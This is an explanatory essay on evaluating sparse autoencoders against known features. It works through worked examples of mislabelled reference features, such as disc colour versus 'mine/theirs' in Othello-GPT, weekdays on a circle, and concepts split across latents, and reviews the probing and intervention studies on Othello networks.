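# Judging sparse autoencoders when the designer's ground truth is not what the network uses

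## What it means to test a dictionary against known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained on the internal activations of a neural network. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions, called a dictionary. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network. Researchers hope the entries will match things the network itself represents, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a piece on a chessboard.

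Checking whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the features a network uses requires some idea of what those features are. Several groups have therefore tested SAEs on models whose features they believe they know, and have scored each dictionary by how well it matches those features. But if the designers list features that the network does not use, a dictionary that describes the network correctly can score badly.

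### Activations, features and dictionaries

A network processes an input in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each position belongs to a token (a word or part of a word). The residual stream is a running vector at each position that starts as the token's initial encoding, and each layer adds its output to it.

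A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The feature's strength is then how far the activation extends along that direction, and pushing the activation along it changes the output to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong version of this linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak version, in which only some do. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

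Superposition is the further hypothesis that networks represent many more features than their activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and features stored along these interfere with each other only slightly when few are active at once. If networks do this, single neurons will respond to several unrelated properties, which is why researchers look for directions instead of interpreting neurons one by one.

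An SAE searches for those directions without labels. For an activation x, its encoder computes one non-negative number fᵢ(x) for each dictionary entry, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector. A latent is one entry of the dictionary: the direction dᵢ, which has length one, together with its activation fᵢ(x) on each input. Training minimises the average of

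‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for using fewer and weaker latents. Without the fixed length of dᵢ, training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest latents. The dictionaries are large: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, or 32 for every dimension of the activation.

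This objective doesn't refer to the features the network uses. Suppose a network adds 3 units of one feature and 4 units of another, along perpendicular directions. A dictionary with a latent for each feature has a penalty of 7λ. A single latent pointing along the combined vector reconstructs it exactly with an activation of 5, so its penalty is only 5λ. The objective can therefore favour a latent for the combination when two features often occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports signs of this in artificial data. With more correlated features, reconstruction improved while the latents matched the individual features slightly less well.

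### Why known features are worth having

Nobody knows which features a dictionary for an ordinary language model should contain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the problem is circular, because researchers train SAEs to find those features. Evaluations therefore rely on proxies: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, whether the inputs that activate a latent share a describable theme, whether a few latents predict a labelled concept, and whether editing latents changes the output as intended.

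Korznikov and colleagues tested these proxies with SAEs that could hardly have learned the right features. In one baseline they froze the dictionary directions at random values, in another they froze the encoder, and in a looser one they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept prediction (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), and did somewhat worse on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). Training can still shape the looser baseline, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 that training determines. Even so, a good proxy score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features.

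*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks several proxies for SAE quality on synthetic data. This was the only setting where the experimenters could compute an SAE's true quality and compare each proxy with it.

### Three sources of known features

The most direct way to know the features is to generate the activations without a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space to serve as the features. For each sample, a random process selects which features fire, about 34 on average. Some can fire only when a broader "parent" feature does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The activation is the sum of the firing features plus a constant, so every feature is a direction by construction and the list of features is complete.

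Even here, the best SAE design reached an F1 of only about 0.88 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and misses), while classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results when they planted 3,200 features of very unequal frequency in 100 dimensions. All four of their SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

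The two studies' results differ partly because one averages over latents and the other over features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute F1 for each latent, paired with its closest feature, so a feature with no latent doesn't lower the score. Their SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Korznikov and colleagues average over features, so every missing feature lowers the score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear representation hypothesis, because their SAEs fell short even when that hypothesis was guaranteed to hold. This is a good reply to anyone who blames every failure on exotic representations, but it does not establish why an SAE fails on a real network, where a weak SAE and a wrong assumption about the features can both contribute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought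 to model.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle course by using simulated worlds. It studies networks that learned chess and the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Replaying the moves gives the exact board at every point, so the researchers could define 768 properties for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello, and look for each of them among the latents. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it represents the position in some way.

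But the rules of chess don't determine the format in which a network stores the board. Karvonen and colleagues show one latent that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move, whereas they list knights as white or black. They acknowledge that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

Researchers can apply the same approach to ordinary language models by using prompt templates. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. They knew these attributes because they wrote the sentences.

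Before scoring any SAE, the researchers tested whether GPT-2 uses the attributes they had labelled. They used the labels to build a supervised dictionary, with entries for the attribute values, and checked that the model could do the task with the dictionary's reconstructions and that swapping entries changed the answer as expected. They note that some choices of attributes would fail these checks. They also designed an editing test that can pick different latents for each prompt, so that a dictionary would not score poorly merely because it was organised around different attributes. They warn that their evaluation could still overlook a useful dictionary that does not fit the categories people find natural.

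We can be sure which features the activations contain only if we planted them there. Features taken from a game board or a template describe the input, and we need separate evidence that the network represents them.

### Exists, decodable, used

We can check whether there is a bishop on f5 by replaying the game's moves, without looking inside the network. This doesn't show whether the activations carry that information or whether the network uses it.

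To show that a variable is decodable, researchers train a probe, a classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to predict the variable from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in an easily accessible form. Success with a more flexible probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may compute the variable itself. For example, the moves of a chess game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the position from any activation that preserves the list of moves, even if the network never computed it.

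Barez and colleagues describe a common safeguard called the control task. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity could explain its success. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or the probe may be too simple to read it.

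Showing that the network uses a variable takes an intervention: researchers edit an activation during a run and see whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. They can erase the component of an activation h along a probe's direction w, which leaves

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

or add a multiple of w, or copy in part of the activation from a run on a different input, a technique called activation patching. The prediction has to be specific, because almost any large disturbance changes the output somehow. An edit that takes the bishop off f5 should make that bishop's moves improbable and leave unrelated moves alone. If erasing a variable changes nothing, that is weaker evidence, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

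How accurately a probe decodes a feature can be a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. In its final layers, linear probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations from another image didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same patches, but transplanting their activations from an image with two objects into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2.

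The experiment used one small model and artificial images, and transplanting a patch moves all the information in it. In a test with three objects, transplanting the rectangle's patch raised the model's answer from 1 to 2 but never to the true total of 3. So the experiment shows that the network reads those patches, but not that the variable it reads there is the count.

The latents of a dictionary show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares latents that matter only to a probe with latents that matter to both the probe and the model's output. Removing the shared latents flipped the model's answers substantially more often than removing the same number of probe-only latents.

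A list of features used to score a dictionary should be based on interventions, but many lists are based on weaker evidence. The dictionary may also contain latents that are irrelevant to the computation. An SAE learns only from activations, without information about how later layers use them, so some of its latents may represent leftover information that later layers never use. These latents accurately describe the activations but not the network's computation.

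### Three forms a feature can take

A test can miss a variable that the network uses if the test assumes the wrong shape for the variable's representation. In the simplest case, the variable occupies a single direction, and a linear probe with one output measures its strength.

Other features need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write an activation as a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a short vector instead of a single number and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into activation space. To avoid simply relabelling a group of one-dimensional features, they count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, and so does a set of dog breeds if only one is active at a time.

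A linear probe with two outputs can recover a circle, such as one with the seven days of the week at equal angles, where day k has the coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The two coordinates do not vary independently, and no single axis keeps all neighbouring days equally far apart. Along the axis through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, although they are two days apart on the circle. A yes-or-no probe for "Monday" also succeeds, with any threshold between 0.62 and 1, so its success does not show that Monday has a direction of its own.

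Linear methods fail altogether on some representations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, trained to memorise and repeat tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction, in nested layers that the authors compare to an onion. Any direction cuts across several layers, so no set of separate linear subspaces isolates the positions. Larger networks used a linear subspace for each position, but the authors found that these networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

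Researchers have called both the circle and the onion "non-linear". Barez and colleagues cite both results as evidence against linearity. Engels and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace, but non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. The difference between the circle and the onion matters when testing a dictionary because linear probes and linear edits still work on a circle once they cover both of its dimensions, but adding dimensions does not help them separate the layers of an onion.

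## How scoring against the wrong features penalises a faithful dictionary

To score a dictionary against known features, researchers start with a list of variables, called reference features, and the correct value of each one on every input. A dictionary is faithful if its latents, singly or in groups, correspond to the variables the network computes with. If the reference features are different variables, a faithful dictionary can get a low score (a false failure), and a dictionary that misses the network's variables can get a high one (a false pass). Both errors appear in examples small enough to work out by hand.

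### From latents to a score

A latent has a numerical activation on each input, while a reference feature such as "there is a black disc on this square" is usually true or false. To compare them, researchers choose a threshold and treat the latent as firing whenever its activation exceeds it. They then count the true positives (TP, the latent fires and the feature is present), the false positives (FP, it fires and the feature is absent) and the false negatives (FN, it stays silent and the feature is present):

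precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on. F1 is high only when both are high.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a latent activates more strongly on a random input with the feature than on a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect latent scores 1 and an unrelated one scores 0.5.

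F1 has no fixed chance level. A latent that fires on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, where p is the share of inputs with the feature. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a feature present on half of inputs and 0.02 for one present on 1%. An F1 of 0.5 is well above this baseline for the rarer feature but below it for the more common one.

The usual procedure scores every latent against each reference feature, keeps the highest score for each feature, and averages these scores across features. Karvonen and colleagues use F1 and try firing thresholds from zero to 90% of a latent's maximum activation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image models and counts any positive activation as firing. Another option is to count the reference features whose best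 latent passes a cut-off, such as an AUROC of 0.9.

When only the best match among thousands of latents counts, a larger dictionary has more chances to match a feature by luck. Klotz and colleagues found that scores rose with size even for untrained SAEs, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Researchers who know the true directions can compare directions instead of firing patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with true features, using each at most once, to maximise total cosine similarity, then report the average over the pairs.

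Even with a correct feature list, a perfect dictionary may not rank first. One of the synthetic test cases in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* was an oracle, a dictionary built from the true directions with exactly the right activations. One benchmark trains a probe on data where two attributes always occur together, deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. It ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The scoring procedure caused that error, but in the examples below the procedure works as intended and the error comes from the list.

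### "Mine" scored as "black"

Networks trained on Othello track whether a disc belongs to the player to move, not whether it is black, as the next section describes. For one occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). Let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then c = m × s, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

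| Disc | To move | m | s | c | "Mine" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) | fires |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) | fires |
| Theirs | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) | silent |
| Theirs | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) | silent |

Suppose all four cases are equally likely and a latent fires exactly when m = +1. Its F1 is 1 against the reference feature "mine". Its F1 against "black" is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, because the four cases give one true positive, one false positive and one false negative. Its AUROC against "black" is also 0.5, because it fires on half the black discs and half the white ones. A latent that fired on every input would have an F1 of 0.67 against "black", so the best-match procedure would choose it over the latent that describes the network correctly.

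Adding similar latents doesn't raise the best score, because "Theirs", "Black to move" and "White to move" each have an F1 of 0.5 against "black" too. The dictionary contains everything needed to work out the colour, but its best single latent predicts it no better than chance.

A weighted sum of m and s can't recover the colour either. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b made the sum positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases would require

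w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0,

and adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases would require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0,

and adding these gives b < 0. No b satisfies both. This is the exclusive-or problem: the answer depends on whether two variables agree, and a straight line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

A linear probe for colour will therefore fail on activations that store only m and s, each along its own direction, but it can succeed if the network also stores their product. Comparing a colour probe with an ownership probe can thus reveal a wrong label before anyone trains a dictionary.

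### One concept spread over two latents

Suppose the reference feature is A, and the dictionary has one latent for "A and B" and another for "A and not B". Suppose also that B is true on 50 of 100 inputs with A. Each latent then fires on 50 of these inputs and never fires without A, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 100/(100 + 50) = 0.67. Its AUROC is 0.75, because half the inputs with A score above every input without it and the other half tie. With a cut-off of 0.9, A would count as missing from the dictionary. But every input with A activates one of the two latents, and no other input activates either, so their union has an F1 of 1.

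The penalty grows with the number of latents that split A. If k latents divide A equally, each has a recall of 1/k and an F1 of 2/(k + 1), which is 0.4 for four latents and 0.18 for ten. The penalty is smaller when the split is uneven. If B is true in 90% of the cases of A, the latent that covers those cases has an F1 of 0.95 by itself.

This pattern can arise because the network itself makes the finer distinction, in which case the list is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the example of "is the letter L", which a language model might represent as separate features for the capital and lower-case letter. The pattern can also arise when the list is right and the network represents A as one feature, but the dictionary splits it because encoding combinations reduced the sparsity penalty during training. The F1 scores are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to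 tell the cases apart.

### Days on a circle scored as a line

Now take the circle of weekdays described earlier, with day k at the angle θ = 2πk/7. Suppose the designers expect a single direction running from Monday to Sunday, so they number the days from 0 to 6 and fit the number by linear regression:

predicted day = α + β cos θ + γ sin θ

Over the seven days, the cosines and the sines each sum to zero, their squares each sum to 3.5, and the products of each day's cosine and sine sum to zero. We can therefore compute each coefficient separately. α is the average day number, 3. β is the sum of k cos θ divided by 3.5, or −3.5/3.5 = −1. γ is the sum of k sin θ divided by 3.5, or −7.27/3.5 = −2.08.

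| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

The squared errors sum to 9.41, and the squared distances of the day numbers from their average sum to 28. R², the share of variation the regression explains, is therefore 1 − 9.41/28 = 0.66. Rounding the predictions gives the right answer for only three of the seven days, although the activations identify all seven correctly.

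Monday and Sunday account for 8 of the 9.41 units of error. They are neighbours on the circle but six apart in the numbering, and no linear function of the circle's coordinates can reproduce that jump. If the numbering started on Sunday, R² would be the same, but the large errors would fall on Sunday and Saturday. Twelve months numbered in the same way around a circle would give an R² of 0.63.

Best-match F1 has a similar problem with this circle. Four latents that fire in proportion to the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates can reconstruct every point exactly. If we score them against seven yes-or-no features, one per day, and choose the best threshold for each, Monday, Wednesday and Saturday get an F1 of 1. The other four days get 0.67, because any threshold on the best latent that includes the day also includes a neighbouring day. The average is 0.81, even though the dictionary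 loses no information about the day.

### High scores for variables the network ignores

A wrong list can also raise a score. Suppose an activation carries two independent yes-or-no variables, U and V, each true half the time, and later layers read only V. If the list contains only U, a dictionary with a latent for U gets an F1 of 1, and one with a latent only for V gets 0.5. Someone studying the network's computation would want the opposite ranking.

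Correlation makes the error harder to notice. If U and V are each true half the time but agree on 90% of inputs, a latent for V has an F1 of 0.9 against U. Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting frequency instead. A latent that tracks frequency could also score well as a part-of-speech latent.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% by guessing. A dictionary with latents for the correct answer could score well on these trials, but those latents would not explain the model's wrong answers. The model may still use the same information on trials it gets right, so whether it uses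 a variable can depend on the input.

False passes can also occur because F1 and AUROC measure when latents fire but not the directions they add to the reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shuffled the directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B among its latents, which left the firing patterns unchanged but attached them to the wrong vectors. A classifier that used five latents at a time had an accuracy of 0.857 with the shuffled SAE and 0.858 with the original. The shuffling was obvious only in tests that relied on the directions. For example, on one measure of whether editing a fact leaves related facts unchanged, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents still reached 0.744 on the classifier test.

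### Matching the remedy to the error

When the list has the wrong variable, researchers can relabel the data. Replaying an Othello game gives both the colour of each disc and whose turn it is, so they can compute "mine" for every position and score the same dictionary again without retraining it. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretable latents in their game models usually described the board relative to the player to move, so they avoided the problem by collecting activations only at the token just before White's move. With the turn fixed, "mine" and "white" are the same variable, so a latent that tracks "mine" is no longer wrongly scored as a failure, but the test cannot distinguish which of the two a latent tracks.

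Grouping latents would not have fixed the colour example. The union of "mine" and "Black to move" has an F1 of 0.4 against "black", and the union of "mine" and "theirs" fires on every disc, so its F1 is again 0.67. Only a rule that checks whether ownership and turn agree will recover the colour. But if we allow arbitrary rules, we may credit the dictionary with something the rule computed, just as a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network never did.

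A union of latents, which fires when any of them fires, suits a concept that the dictionary has divided into cases. Klotz and colleagues build a union by selecting the latent that best matches the human label, setting aside the positive examples it covers, and repeating this on the remaining examples until the union's F1 stops rising. On photographs of birds and everyday scenes, unions of up to three latents consistently scored higher than single latents, though still well below probes trained with labels. But the paper's illustration is a "striped belly" divided into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Detecting that concept requires both latents to fire at once, and a union would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies.

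*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* offers some evidence that grouping helps when the reference features are combinations of the true ones. It compared classifiers that used one latent with classifiers that used sixteen, and tested whether ranking 35 SAEs by classifier accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by how well their learned directions matched the true ones. For concepts made of two or three true features, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 with one latent to 0.87 with sixteen. For concepts that were single true features, it fell from 0.70 to 0.49, and with sixteen latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, so accuracy barely distinguished them. The right group size therefore depends on how the reference features relate to the network's own, which we don't know for a real network.

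Larger groups also have more chances to match by coincidence. Klotz and colleagues tested their matches on photographs edited to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. For one SAE design trained on the bird photographs, match scores rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 latents, but the response to these edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. This test shows whether a latent follows an attribute of the image, but not whether the vision model uses that attribute.

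When the days lie on a circle, regressing on cos θ and sin θ instead of the day number gives an R² of 1. This removes the false failure but does not prove that the days form a circle. If the network gave each day its own independent direction, a linear map could send those seven directions to seven points on a circle, or to the numbers 0 to 6, without error. Researchers therefore also have to check how the days are arranged in the activations.

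Changing the scoring cannot reveal that the network ignores a variable, and a probe is also a poor guide to whether the network uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the latents most aligned with a probe for true and false statements overlapped by only about 12% with those estimated to affect the model's answer most. Testing whether the network uses a variable requires an intervention.

The same check applies after any of the other repairs. "Mine" could be as decodable as "black" and just as unused. A better score after relabelling, grouping or reshaping shows that the new target fits the latents, but an intervention is still needed to show that the network uses it.

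## Othello models track "mine" and "theirs", not black and white

The disc-colour example in the previous section comes from a real network. Researchers first probed it for black and white discs and concluded that it stored the board in a non-linear form. Others then found that it stored the board linearly, but as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Both groups used probes rather than dictionaries, but they had to choose which variables to look for, as does anyone who writes a list of reference features.

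### The game and the network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. Discs never leave the board, so each move fills one square and a full game lasts 60 moves.

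In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses it as a test case, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The model takes the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. The data doesn't include colours, flips or the shape of the board.

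Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%. Since the legal moves depend on every earlier flip, the researchers suspected that the network kept track of the board.

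### A linear failure and a non-linear success

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty and trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. The researchers then tried a probe with two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, but above 25% on an untrained network.

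They also tested whether the network used this information. They chose a disc, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as the opposite colour, then had the network predict the next move. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so each illegal move counted as two errors. The average was 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

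Li and colleagues concluded that the network used a representation of the board to predict moves, and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The second conclusion mattered for SAEs, which rebuild activations by adding up directions and would be a poor tool if networks stored even a simple game board in some other form.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts a discussion between Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the study. As Nanda understands it, Olah predicted that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear.

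### The turn as the missing variable

Nanda found the missing variable while examining neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and the reverse when White was to move. In both cases, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" for the player to move. Nanda later found that the neuron also seemed to require C0 to be empty (he numbers the rows from 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move when the full condition holds.

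*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled every disc by whether it belonged to the player to move, and trained linear probes on the original network. The table gives the best accuracy the paper reports for each kind of probe at any layer. The last column estimates accuracy on occupied squares alone, assuming the probe recognises every empty square.

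| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, all squares | Estimated accuracy, discs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% | 52.9% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The estimate relies on the fact that every move fills one square. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty, which averages 30 of 64, or 46.9%, over the first 59 moves. Games that end early hardly change this, because 99.1% of the random games last the full 60 moves, according to Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score

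46.9% + 53.1% / 2 = 73.4%.

So recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the others could account for all but 1.6 points of the colour probe's 75% accuracy. Empty squares are easy to recognise because a square becomes occupied when its token appears in the move list and then stays occupied. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention step.

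The original linear probes did somewhat better than this, but their best accuracy of 79.6% implies only about 62% on discs under the same assumption, which is much too low to recover the board. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers should compare every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs alone would allow. For colour labels in Othello, a rough floor is the 73.4% that comes from recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of each disc.

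### Why labelling by turn works

A disc's colour is c = m × s, where c is +1 for black, m is +1 for "mine", s is +1 when it is Black's turn, and each is −1 otherwise. Multiplying both sides by m gives m × c = s, because m² = 1. The average of m × c is therefore the average of s, which is close to zero when the turns alternate. So the ownership direction is almost no help to a linear probe for colour trained on all moves, and adding a separate direction for the turn would not help either, by the exclusive-or argument.

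On Black's turns, s is always +1 and colour equals ownership, while on White's turns colour is the exact opposite of ownership. A linear probe for colour should therefore work if it is trained only on alternate moves, and Nanda found that it does, with near-perfect accuracy. When he reversed the probe's predictions, they also transferred reasonably well to the other player's moves. If the network stored colour in a separate direction, the probe would have transferred without the reversal.

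The same variables can explain why a two-layer probe succeeded with colour labels. The expression

|m + s| − |m − s|

is +2 when m and s agree, which makes the disc black, and −2 when they disagree, which makes it white. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so four hidden units are enough to compute colour from ownership and turn. Nanda suspected that the non-linear probes did something like this. The formula shows that they could have, not that they did.

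Ownership also suits the network's task. Suppose four squares in a row are empty, white, white and black. Black can play on the empty square because the new disc would trap the two white ones. If we swap the colours and let White move, the same square is legal. For the player moving, the row is "empty, theirs, theirs, mine" in both cases, so one rule covers both players. A network that stored colours would need two rules, or one rule that also depended on whose turn it was.

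### Evidence that the network uses ownership

Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing test with vector addition instead of gradient descent. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the residual stream at each layer. The average number of errors per board fell from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the earlier method's 0.12. They also removed discs by adding the "empty" vector, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

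The "mine" vector is the same whoever is to move, so it makes the model treat a disc as black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A single direction for colour could not do this. The edits worked only when they covered enough layers. The researchers suggest that later layers may otherwise use information written before the edit, or may partly undo the edit.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board that such edits would miss. A linear probe for each square read its state from the activations after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations, a new probe trained on what remained was 33% accurate, no better than random guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a non-linear copy or one at another layer.

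Attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, provide further evidence. Some attend only to moves by the player to move, and others only to the opponent's. A head that tracked Black's moves would attend to the same positions throughout the game, but these heads switch between odd and even positions after every move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) studied a separately trained eight-layer network and found that heads of these two kinds made up more than 99% of its third and fourth layers. Attention patterns show where a head gets its information but not how later layers use it, so the edits are stronger evidence.

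### Which conclusion failed

The first study's measurements were sound, and Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict it. Ownership and turn together determine every disc's colour, so the board was decodable. The edits worked because the turn is fixed on any single board, which makes changing a white disc to black the same edit as changing its owner. The edits showed that the network used the state of the board, but they could not distinguish a network that stored colours from one that stored ownership.

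It was a mistake to infer from the failure of linear colour probes that the network did not store the board linearly, because the network could be storing a variable other than colour. Colour is a non-linear function of the activations, but a linear probe on the same activations can correctly predict ownership ("mine" or "theirs") for at least 99.5% of squares.

Nanda and colleagues compare this with a network that computes gravity. Suppose one of its neurons represents the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description is more natural because Newton's law divides by the squared distance. They call the choice of black and white an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

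### Variables missing from the new list

Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, in addition to ownership and emptiness. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 of 0.97. When they subtracted the probe's direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network's predictions moved towards the board on which that disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

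This edit removed 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for the ownership edit on its own set of boards. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the move, so it is "theirs" for the player moving next. The "flipped" direction may therefore overlap with the "theirs" direction, and subtracting it may work partly by changing the disc's owner. To measure the separate effect of "flipped", researchers would have to remove any overlap before making the edit.

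The network sometimes works out the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's final output step, applied early, gave the right set of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on.

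Requiring a probe to read all 64 squares correctly is strict. A probe that is 99% accurate on each square would read the whole board correctly only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). The researchers therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only those that make each legal move possible, and found the same pattern.

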